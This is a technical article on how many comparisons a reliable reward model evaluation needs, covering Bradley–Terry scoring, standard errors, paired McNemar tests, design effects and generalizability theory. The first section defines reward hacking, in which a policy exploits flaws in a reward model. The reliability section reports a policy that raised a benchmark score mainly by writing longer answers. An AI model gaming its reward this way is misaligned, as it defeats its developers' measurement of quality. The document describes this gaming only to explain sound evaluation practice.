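# How many comparisons a reliable reward model evaluation needs

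## What a reward model evaluation measures and when it is reliable

A reward model scores or ranks candidate responses to a prompt. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because people cannot grade every answer a language model writes during training. A reward model evaluation checks those scores against the verdicts of people or of an automatic checker, usually through a set of comparisons. In each comparison, the evaluator takes two responses to the same prompt, one of them labelled as better, and records whether the reward model gives that one the higher score. Public leaderboards rank dozens of reward models by the share of comparisons they get right, and adjacent models often differ by less than one percentage point. A ranking is reliable if a fresh set of comparisons would produce the same order, which depends on how many comparisons the test contains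 and how its makers constructed them.

### How a reward model works

Developers make most reward models by copying a language model and training the copy on preference data, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models. The data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from the public dataset PRISM in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect choices like this because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

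To turn the copy into a reward model, developers replace its final layer, which would have predicted the next word, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Training then pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

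Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The raw scores of two reward models are therefore not comparable. The developer Skywork gives an example on the page for its own models, where two of them score a right and a wrong answer to the same arithmetic problem. The larger model gives the right answer 0.5625 and the wrong one −8.5, while the smaller model gives them 13.6875 and −9.1875. An accuracy test counts only whether the right answer scores higher, so both models pass on this example.

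A generative reward model is a language model that reads instructions, the prompt and the responses, then writes which response is better or what score each deserves. The evaluator can count its correct and incorrect judgments in the same way.

Reward models have two main uses, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally penalize the policy for moving too far from the starting model, because a policy that drifts can exploit flaws in the reward model, a failure called reward hacking. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. A language model writes n responses, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring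 one.

### From one item to a ranking

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows a benchmark item with the scores that the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave its responses. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The first response correctly describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The label ranks the first response above the other two.

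The reward model scored the three responses 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. It scored the first response, which is correct, higher than the second, so that comparison is a hit. It scored the third, the longer wrong answer, higher than the first, so that comparison is a miss. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.01 gives the correct answer only a 50.25% probability of being preferred, yet this hit counts as much as the one with a nine-point lead in the apple sum.

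Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of comparisons. On this item alone it would be one in two, which is also the expected score from random guessing. That expected score depends on the test's format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives the reward model four responses, one of which is right, so guessing scores 25% on average, and a score of 70% is further above chance there than on a test made of pairs.

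Benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy, usually averaged across several domains, and their makers have to decide how much weight each domain gets. Malik and colleagues weight six domains equally, although one contains 495 prompts and another 102, so a single prompt in the smaller domain moves the final score almost five times as much as one in the larger. The ranking also depends on the weights. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best mathematics score among the leading models but came fifth overall.

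### What counts as a comparison

Two tests with the same number of comparisons can contain very different numbers of prompts and responses. A test with 1,000 comparisons may have 1,000 prompts with two responses each, for a total of 2,000 responses. Five responses form ten pairs, so 100 prompts with five responses each also give 1,000 comparisons, but with only 500 responses.

Results on the ten pairs from one prompt also tend to be correlated. A reward model that lacks a fact the prompt depends on can get several pairs wrong at once. In addition, a reward model that outputs numbers gives the five responses only five scores, which determine all ten comparisons. Ten independent comparisons could produce 1,024 different patterns of right and wrong results, but five distinct scores can be ordered in only 120 ways. Ten comparisons on one prompt will therefore usually provide less evidence than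 ten comparisons on ten prompts, though only experiments can show how much less.

Developers ran into the same problem in training. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were independent. To fix this, the team averaged all the pairs from each prompt into a single update.

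Published tests follow no common convention for reporting their size. For each prompt, RM-Bench has three versions of a right answer and three of a wrong one, in different styles. It compares each right version with each wrong one, so one prompt yields nine comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, or about six responses per prompt on average.

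One annotator may label each pair, or several may vote on it. If three people label each of 1,000 pairs, the test uses 3,000 judgements but still has 1,000 comparisons. The extra votes make each label more reliable but don't test the reward model on any new pairs. A useful description of a test's size therefore gives the number of prompts, the responses per prompt and the labels per pair.

### Reliability and validity

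Reliability is the degree to which a result would repeat if the test conditions were sampled again. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people use it to assess, which for a reward model is usually the quality of the policy trained on it. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable but wrong, to use an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of language models as judges, likewise treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Adding comparisons to a test reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

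A reward model evaluation can give consistent results without measuring response quality. If the better response in a test were always the longer one, a reward model that only counted words would score 100% on that test and on every new set of prompts built the same way, but a policy trained on it would learn to ramble. Similar problems occur in practice. Liu and colleagues found that when the wrong response had the more attractive style, a leading reward model picked the right one only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a policy that, after training on a small reward model, raised its score on a chat benchmark mainly by writing longer answers.

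*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three established benchmarks. Each supervised the training of the same policy under the same settings, and the reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving in independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A larger benchmark of the same kind could have measured the small difference in accuracy more precisely, but it would have been no better at predicting the collapse. This is one pair of models in one set-up, so it shows that such failures happen but is little evidence of how often.

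The validity of a benchmark also depends on how the reward model will be used. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and then used each for best-of-16 sampling on other tasks. The benchmark scores correlated with the sampling results at 0.87. The researchers also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models, and the benchmark predicted the quality of those policies much less precisely. It identified the poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and had seen similar prompts. Without that match, some of the top-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all.

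Accuracy may predict training results poorly in part because it treats every wrong ordering as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong orderings do no damage in reinforcement learning and a few even help. Weighting the errors by their harm usually made the scores correlate better with the trained models' performance, but the correlation could still be weak. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the results of training.

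Unreliable measurement may explain some of these disappointing correlations. Noise in a ranking limits how strongly it can correlate with training results, and it affects the order most at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close together. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity, but not sufficient.

### Three claims that a test may support

How reliable a test needs to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. In the published results for RewardBench 2, for example, PGRM, a reward model from Databricks, scored 80.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5.

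The most modest conclusion is that PGRM scores about 80%. This is an absolute score, so it depends on how difficult the test is overall. A new sample with harder mathematics prompts would lower it even if PGRM had not changed.

The claim that PGRM beats Gemini 2.5 Pro is about the difference between their scores. An unusually hard sample of prompts matters less here because it lowers both scores. The difference depends on the prompts where one model succeeds and the other fails. But the gap is only half a point, so a test could measure PGRM's own score well enough and still not show which model is better.

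The most demanding claim is that the whole ranking is stable. Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, which makes 210 pairs, and for the ranking to be perfectly stable, all of them would have to stay in the same order on a new test. Eight of the 21 models scored between 75.3 and 76.7, so those eight are unlikely to come out in the same order twice. A test that is far too easy may also separate strong reward models from weak ones correctly but give all of them misleading scores.

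Researchers usually express the stability of a ranking as a rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the exact reverse. Spearman's version uses the distance between each model's two ranks, while Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top ranks. If only the best two of 21 models swapped places, Kendall's tau would still be 0.99, even though a developer choosing the top model would choose a different one.

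### Where the variation comes from

A new test could differ from the old one in several ways, which measurement theorists call facets. The prompts are a sample of those the makers could have used. The responses are also a sample, since other language models, or the same ones on another try, would have written different answers. The labels depend on who the annotators were. Lambert and colleagues report that annotators disagreed often enough in older preference test sets to cap accuracy at 60 to 70%.

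The remaining sources of variation are in the reward model. Retraining it on the same data with a different random seed produces a slightly different model. This matters for comparing training recipes, but not for evaluating a finished model that someone has downloaded. Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use reinforcement learning to adopt a top model's recipe rather than the model itself, so those developers need to account for this variation. A generative reward model may also give a different verdict when the evaluator repeats the same comparison.

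Each facet, such as the test items or the raters, contributes its own share of the variation in scores, called its variance component. A change that reduces one component can leave another unchanged. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that adding items to a test doesn't help if the problem is disagreement among raters.

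## How many comparisons it takes to tell two reward models apart

In the simplest case, both reward models are finished, every label is right, and each comparison has its own prompt. Tests can then differ only in which comparisons they contain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyses language model evaluations this way, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a large, unseen population and the score on the sample as an estimate of the score on the population. Real tests depart from the simple case, usually in ways that increase the number of comparisons needed. For instance, wrong labels shrink the measured gap between two models.

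### The margin of error on one accuracy

Accuracy is a proportion, like a candidate's share in an opinion poll. For a reward model with accuracy a on n independent comparisons, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one) is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

About 95% of tests give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. At 75% accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the margin of error is about ±2.7 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. One RewardBench 2 domain has only 102 prompts, and with that many comparisons the margin at 75% accuracy would be ±8.4 points.

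*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It has between 767 and 1,074 questions in each of its three domains, and its 95% margins of error run from ±2.7 to ±3.6 points. The paper presents these margins as confirmation that its ranking of six reward models is robust. They support the ranking of models many points apart, but they can't show which of two models one point apart is better. Each margin also applies to a single model's score, whereas a ranking depends on the differences between models' scores on the same test.

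### Two models on the same comparisons

An unusually hard sample lowers both models' scores, and this shared error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

To see how much cancels, score each comparison +1 if only model A gets it right, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these scores is the accuracy gap, Δ. The average of their squares is the discordance rate, d, which is the share of comparisons on which the two models choose different responses. The variance of the measured gap is therefore

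Var(gap) = (d − Δ²) / n

Suppose we test reward models A and B on 1,000 comparisons and they disagree on 200, with A right on 110 and B right on 90. A leads by two percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, so B may well be the better model. The other 800 comparisons don't help show which model is better, because both models got the same result on each.

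Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data. It uses only the disagreements. If A wins b of them and B wins c, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the value is 20² / 200, or 2.0. The exact version of the test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. The chance that 200 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 110 to 90 is about 18%. For a significant result on the exact test, model A would have needed at least 115 of the 200, a lead of three points.

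When two reward models choose the same response, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the pairs where they disagree need labels to compare their accuracy. Many other evaluations don't allow this saving. An evaluator can run both models on unlabelled pairs, measure d, the share on which they disagree, and then collect labels for those pairs alone. With d at 20%, a test of 3,900 pairs needs about 780 labels to measure the gap between the models, although measuring either model's own accuracy still takes all 3,900. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, testing models only on the pairs where they disagree most.

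### Sample sizes for a given gap

To plan a test, an evaluator has to fix two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good models and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. For a paired test with these settings, the required number of comparisons is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ² ≈ 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

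If two reward models disagree on 20% of comparisons, detecting a five-point gap in accuracy takes about 620 comparisons, a two-point gap 3,900 and a one-point gap 15,700. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

An unpaired test, in which each model is scored on its own sample, includes the full sampling error of both scores. At 75% accuracy, it needs about 7,400 comparisons per model to detect a two-point gap, nearly twice the paired figure. This matters to anyone comparing published accuracies without the item-by-item results, because summary scores are not enough to calculate d. It also matters when using planning software. By default, the library *evalci* (2026) calculates power for two separate samples, but it also offers a simulation for models that tend to succeed on the same items.

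The discordance rate varies widely. For two models of equal accuracy a whose errors have correlation r, it is 2a(1 − a)(1 − r). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports accuracy and error correlation for language models judging 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20, which implies that two of them disagree on about 36% of pairs. Three Gemini models averaged 87% and 0.42, implying a rate of about 13%. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% and 0.56, implying a rate of only 6.5%. The table shows how many comparisons are needed at each rate for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

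| Accuracy gap | d = 6.5% | d = 13% | d = 20% | d = 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 200 | 400 | 620 | 1,120 |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 2,500 | 3,900 | 7,100 |
| 1 point | 5,100 | 10,200 | 15,700 | 28,200 |
| 0.5 points | 20,400 | 40,800 | 62,800 | 113,000 |

Strong judges thus need fewer comparisons for a gap of a given size, but the gaps between them also tend to be smaller, since models at 92% accuracy have only eight points left to gain. The discordance rate d depends on the test as well as the models. On pairs from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their discordance rate comes to about 16%.

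Miller's worked example gives a lower figure, 969 questions to detect a three-point gap, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The example assumes graded scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/9 in their differences. Reward model accuracy scores each comparison as either right or wrong, and detecting the same gap at a discordance rate of 20% takes about 1,740 comparisons.

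If a pilot isn't possible, earlier results can be used to estimate d. Card and colleagues compared all the systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.99 between how often two systems agreed on the validation questions and how often they agreed on the test questions.

### Significance and the order of two models

These sample sizes are what a single test needs to show that a gap is real. Ranking two models correctly takes fewer comparisons. With a true gap of two points, a discordance rate of 20% and 1,000 comparisons, the better model scores higher about 92% of the time, and two such tests agree on the order about 86% of the time. Around 1,350 comparisons raise the chance of a correct ranking to 95%. But someone with only one set of results doesn't know whether the true gap is two points or a tenth of a point.

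Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. In the 1,000-comparison example, a lead must reach about three points to be significant. If the true gap is two points, every significant lead for the better model overstates it by about half or more, and the average significant lead is nearly four points. Card and colleagues warn of this effect and found that underpowered comparisons are widespread in natural language processing. On SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 items, they estimated that a new system would have to beat the best existing one by about one point for an adequately powered comparison, but the average published improvement was 0.57 points. They predicted adequate power for only 46% of the improvements they collected from earlier papers.

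### Several pairs from one prompt

The calculations so far assume independent comparisons, but pairs that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If each prompt supplies k pairs, and the results on any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 pairs give as much information as about 455 independent ones. The margin of error on an accuracy of 75% widens from ±2.7 to ±4.0 points. If the same correlation holds for the differences between two models, detecting a two-point gap takes about 8,600 pairs instead of 3,900. Adding pairs to the same prompts can't raise the effective number of independent comparisons above the number of prompts divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit for 200 prompts is about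 667.

The formula requires a value for ρ and assumes that it is the same for every two pairs, which is doubtful when some pairs share a response and others share only the prompt. Clustered standard errors, which Miller brought from the social sciences to language model evaluations, avoid both problems. To calculate them, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each result, adds up the differences within each prompt and squares each prompt's total. The evaluator then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides it by n to get the standard error. The standard error is larger when results within a prompt rise and fall together, because their differences add up instead of mostly cancelling as they would if the results were independent.

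Miller found that the correction can be large on real evaluation data. Clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, so 0.3 is a realistic value for closely related items, though the correlation between pairs of responses to one prompt could be higher or lower.

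To compare two reward models, the evaluator applies the same procedure to the +1, 0 and −1 scores. These scores are often less correlated with one another than each model's right-or-wrong results are, because a prompt on which both models always choose wrongly adds only zeros.

Another remedy is to resample whole prompts. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on pairs of stronger and weaker scientific papers, has the same problem because one paper appears in many pairs. It computes its intervals by resampling papers, rather than pairs, 5,000 times. Such corrections are far from universal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

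Hossain and colleagues show how often treating votes on the same pair as independent changes a conclusion. They took votes from ten judges on each of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges favoured the responses labelled as better. In resampled panels from RewardBench 2's Focus domain, the result was significant 79% of the time when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, but only 52% of the time when each pair was counted once. The average correlation between judges' errors was only 0.21, but with ten votes per pair that makes the design effect 2.85.

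Clustering can reduce the power of a small reward model test, as a legal benchmark illustrates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used the exact McNemar test on 156 pairs and estimated about 90% power to detect a ten-point gain. Under the paired formula, that estimate implies a discordance rate of about 16%. But the benchmark has 100 legal questions, and a tenth of them went into the test set, so the pairs come from only about ten questions, with some 16 pairs each. If the correlation between pairs from the same question were 0.3, the 156 pairs would be worth about 29 independent ones, and the power to detect a ten-point gain would fall below 30%. A gain of that size would not have been a safe result, but the main result probably is, because training raised one model's accuracy on the test from 56.4% to 91.7%.

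### Many models at once

Readers can use a leaderboard to compare many pairs of models. If the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 were all equally good, testing all 210 pairs at the 5% level would produce about ten false differences on average.

The crudest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge reasoning, combines it with McNemar's test. For 210 pairs of models, the threshold becomes 0.024%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a two-point gap at 80% power rises from 3,900 to about 10,200. Someone who decides in advance to test only one new reward model against 20 existing ones makes 20 tests and needs about 7,500 comparisons.

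Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It sorts the results by p-value (the probability of a result at least as lopsided if the models were equally good) and compares the smallest with 0.05/210, the next with 0.05/209 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) used it with exact McNemar tests to compare a decision model for scientific agents with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The new model scored higher in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 28 of them before correction and 26 after. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant, rather than the chance of any false finding. The evalci library offers both methods and applies them to every pair of models, so users cannot correct only for the comparisons that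 look interesting.

No correction can make a ranking of nearly equal models reliable. Among the eight RewardBench 2 models that score between 75.3 and 76.7, adjacent models differ by an average of 0.2 points. At a discordance rate of 20%, a single test of a gap that small would take about 390,000 independent comparisons.

### Lee's limits on human votes

The best-developed work on how many preference judgements are enough concerns people voting between two language models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defines the margin δ as the share of votes for the preferred model minus one half, leaving out ties. To detect that preference with 90% power and a 5% two-sided test takes about

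n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

votes. A model that wins 56% of votes has a margin of 0.06 and needs 731.

Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 0.32, which would take 26 votes to detect. Six pairs (17.6%) were near-ties, with margins of at most 0.10. Their median margin was 0.072, which would take about 506 votes to detect. The share of near-ties was 14.2% in a set of image comparisons and 41% in a set of code comparisons.

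Lee proves a limit on how much an evaluator can gain by concentrating votes on the types of prompt that separate the models best. If one type gets a smaller share of the votes than its share of the prompts, then in the worst case the whole difference between the models lies in that type, where the evaluator has the least evidence. Allocating votes in proportion to how common each type is therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor. When the difference is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no scheme does substantially better than proportional allocation.

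The exception is when the difference is concentrated in a few types, because an evaluator can then use some of the votes to find those types and the rest to test them. In Lee's simulations, this two-stage method did better than proportional allocation when the difference was concentrated, but worse when it was spread out, because the search used up votes. On recorded votes, the method did not improve average power for Chatbot Arena. For MT-Bench, a small set of curated prompts, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which still leaves most differences undetected.

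Lee also argues that curated prompts produce larger margins, but the evidence is mixed. For models tested on both platforms, results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, by a factor of about 1.5. However, the median margin across the 15 MT-Bench pairs was 0.285, slightly below the Arena figure.

Several of these results hold for reward models too. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, and a non-significant result from a small test is not evidence that two models are equal. Lee's advice to run a pilot of 30 to 100 votes is sound, but a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate. A 56% win rate on 50 votes has a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were at the upper end, about 70 votes would be enough to tell the models apart. The interval also includes 50%, an exact tie that no number of votes could resolve.

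Lee's rule tests one preference rate against one half, while a reward model evaluation tests two accuracies against each other, so the rule needs adapting. The closest equivalent to a vote is a comparison on which the two reward models disagree. The better model is right on a share 1/2 + Δ/(2d) of these, so the margin in Lee's rule becomes Δ/(2d), and the rule gives the number of disagreements needed. For a two-point gap and a discordance rate of 20%, the margin is 0.05 and the rule gives about 1,050 disagreements, or 5,250 comparisons, which matches the paired formula at 90% power. Using the two-point gap as δ would give about 6,600 comparisons, which is right only if the models disagree on a quarter of them.

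Lee found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt hardly changed the standard errors on Chatbot Arena, because almost every vote for a given pair of models concerned a different prompt. Reward model benchmarks often take several pairs from each prompt, so this finding does not carry over to them either.

The theorem on allocation needs the most care, because votes between closely matched models have a variance of about one quarter for every prompt type, but the measured gap between two reward models is noisier in domains where they disagree more often. If they disagree on 36% of comparisons in one domain and 4% in another, and the final score weights the domains equally, the most efficient test puts three quarters of its comparisons in the first. This is because the best allocation is proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate. For a two-point gap, this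 test needs 3,100 comparisons, about a fifth fewer than the 3,900 needed with an even split.

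## Generalizability theory applied to reward model tests

The makers of a reward model test choose its prompts, its response pairs and the raters who label them, and other choices could have produced a different ranking of the models. Evaluators can estimate how much each choice affects the scores using generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for exams and essay marking. They can then use the estimates to predict how reliable a test of any planned size and design would be.

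### A universe of possible tests

Classical test theory splits each score into a true score and a single error term. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) traces it to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. If an essay mark is unreliable, the theory can't show whether the questions or the markers are to blame. From the 1930s, several researchers applied analysis of variance, which divides variation among its sources, to this problem. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser turned the idea into a general theory in 1963, in what *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) calls the theory's first article. Most researchers date the theory from the 1972 book by the same three and Harinder Nanda, though *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) points out that the four did most of the work in the 1960s. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability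 Theory* (2001) is a widely cited modern textbook.

Generalizability theory treats a test as one draw from a universe of tests that would have served equally well. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* gives the example of an investigator who plans a writing exam and lists the essay prompts and raters she would accept. Any exam uses only a few of them. A student's universe score is their average score over all the exams the investigator could have assembled from that list. Another investigator might accept different raters, such as school teachers instead of college instructors, and would then estimate a different universe score.

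In a reward model test, the reward model takes the place of the student as the object of measurement. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that evaluators should decide on the object of measurement first, because the same variation can be signal for one purpose and error for another. For instance, a generative reward model may be more accurate with some instructions than with others. If a developer will use the model with one fixed set of instructions, the test should include the effect of those instructions on accuracy, but that effect is error for someone ranking the underlying language models.

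### The parts of a single score

Suppose reward model m judges pair c of responses to prompt p, and rater r has labelled the pair. The score X is 1 if the reward model agrees with the rater and 0 otherwise. In the simplest design, every reward model judges every pair and every rater labels every pair. Each pair belongs to only one prompt, so pairs are nested in prompts, written c:p. A map-reading test used as an example in NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* has the same structure, with 26 questions nested in four passages.

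The score is the overall average μ plus a series of effects:

X = μ + ν_m + ν_p + ν_c:p + ν_r + ν_pr + ν_cr:p + ν_mp + ν_mc:p + ν_mr + ν_mpr + ν_residual

The effect ν_m is how much reward model m's accuracy differs from the average. An effect with several letters in its subscript is what remains for that combination after subtracting the simpler effects. The theory assumes the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of X is the sum of 11 variance components.

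| Component | Source of the variation |
|---|---|
| σ²m | Some reward models are more accurate than others across the whole universe |
| σ²mp | A reward model does unusually well or badly on one prompt, perhaps because it lacks a fact |
| σ²mc:p | A reward model does unusually well or badly on one pair, compared with its other results on that prompt |
| σ²mr | A reward model shares one rater's tastes more than other reward models do |
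| σ²mpr | That match in tastes changes from prompt to prompt |
| σ²residual | Everything else, including raters' slips and changes in a generative reward model's verdict |
| σ²p | Some prompts are harder for all reward models |
| σ²c:p | Some pairs are harder than others on the same prompt |
| σ²r | All reward models agree with some raters more often than with others |
| σ²pr | All reward models find one rater hard to agree with on a particular prompt |
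| σ²cr:p | All reward models find one rater hard to agree with on a particular pair |

A G-study estimates these components from data. A D-study uses them to predict the reliability of a planned test, which can have a different number of prompts, pairs or raters.

### Why prompt difficulty cancels in a ranking

A planned test has n_p prompts, n_c pairs per prompt and n_r raters. To rank the reward models, the evaluator averages each model's scores. If all the models are tested with the same prompts and raters, subtracting the average across models removes the effects they share, such as those of hard prompts or a rater with unusual views. Each model's remaining score is its own effect ν_m plus the averages of the five other effects that contain m.

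Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n. The test contains n_p draws of the model-by-prompt effect, n_p × n_c draws of the model-by-pair effect, and so on, so the variance of the error that can change the ranking is

σ²δ = σ²mp/n_p + σ²mc:p/(n_p·n_c) + σ²mr/n_r + σ²mpr/(n_p·n_r) + σ²residual/(n_p·n_c·n_r)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in the reward models' average scores that comes from real differences between them:

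Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²δ)

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between scores from two tests built the same way. Even a coefficient of 0.9 leaves the order of many models uncertain. If the reward models' accuracies follow a bell curve, two tests with a coefficient of 0.9 rank about 86% of pairs of models in the same order, which is a Kendall's tau of 0.71. With a coefficient of 0.8, they agree on about 80% of pairs. Agreement on 95% of pairs requires a coefficient of about 0.99.

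For an absolute score, such as the claim that a reward model is right 80% of the time, the shared effects no longer cancel. The error variance becomes

σ²Δ = σ²δ + σ²p/n_p + σ²c:p/(n_p·n_c) + σ²r/n_r + σ²pr/(n_p·n_r) + σ²cr:p/(n_p·n_c·n_r)

and the index of dependability, Φ = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²Δ), replaces Eρ². It can never be the larger of the two. Brennan's writing exam, with three prompts and two raters, has an Eρ² of 0.74 and a Φ of 0.68.

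These formulas treat every facet as random, so they assume a new test would draw new prompts and new raters. An evaluator can instead hold a facet fixed. In Brennan's example, reusing the same three prompts in every exam raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, because a student's particular strength on those prompts now counts as signal. However, the results then no longer support conclusions about other prompts.

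Domains are a natural fixed facet in reward model benchmarks, since a new version of a benchmark with mathematics and safety sections would normally keep both. The evaluator can estimate the error variance in each domain, multiply it by the square of that domain's weight and add up the results to get the error variance of the overall score. When the domains have equal weight, as in RewardBench 2, those with the fewest prompts tend to contribute the most error.

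### A worked D-study

As an illustration, suppose σ²m is 0.0025, so the reward models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Suppose also that σ²mp is 0.030 and that the model-by-pair component and the residual add up to 0.120. Each pair has one label, and we assume for now that raters' tastes do not favour any reward model over another.

These values describe a plausible test. Two reward models drawn at random would disagree on about 30% of comparisons. The difference between their results on one pair would have a correlation of 0.2 (0.030 / 0.150) with the difference on another pair from the same prompt. If average accuracy is 75%, the total variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.1875, which leaves 0.035 for the difficulty of prompts and pairs.

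With 1,000 prompts and one pair each, the error variance is 0.150/1,000, or 0.00015, and the reliability is 0.0025/0.00265, or 0.94. Including the difficulty components in the error gives a Φ of 0.93. The table compares this test with three others.

| Design | Comparisons | Responses | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one pair each | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.94 |
| 250 prompts, four separate pairs each | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.91 |
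| 500 prompts, two responses each | 500 | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 200 prompts, five responses each (ten pairs) | 2,000 | 1,000 | about 0.92 |

When the number of comparisons is fixed at 1,000, it is better to use more prompts with fewer comparisons on each. With n_p prompts and N comparisons in total, the error variance here is 0.030/n_p + 0.120/N. Using more prompts reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps whenever σ²mp is above zero. Hardy and colleagues prove the equivalent result for collections of benchmarks that each contain many tasks, and the algebra is the same for prompts containing pairs.

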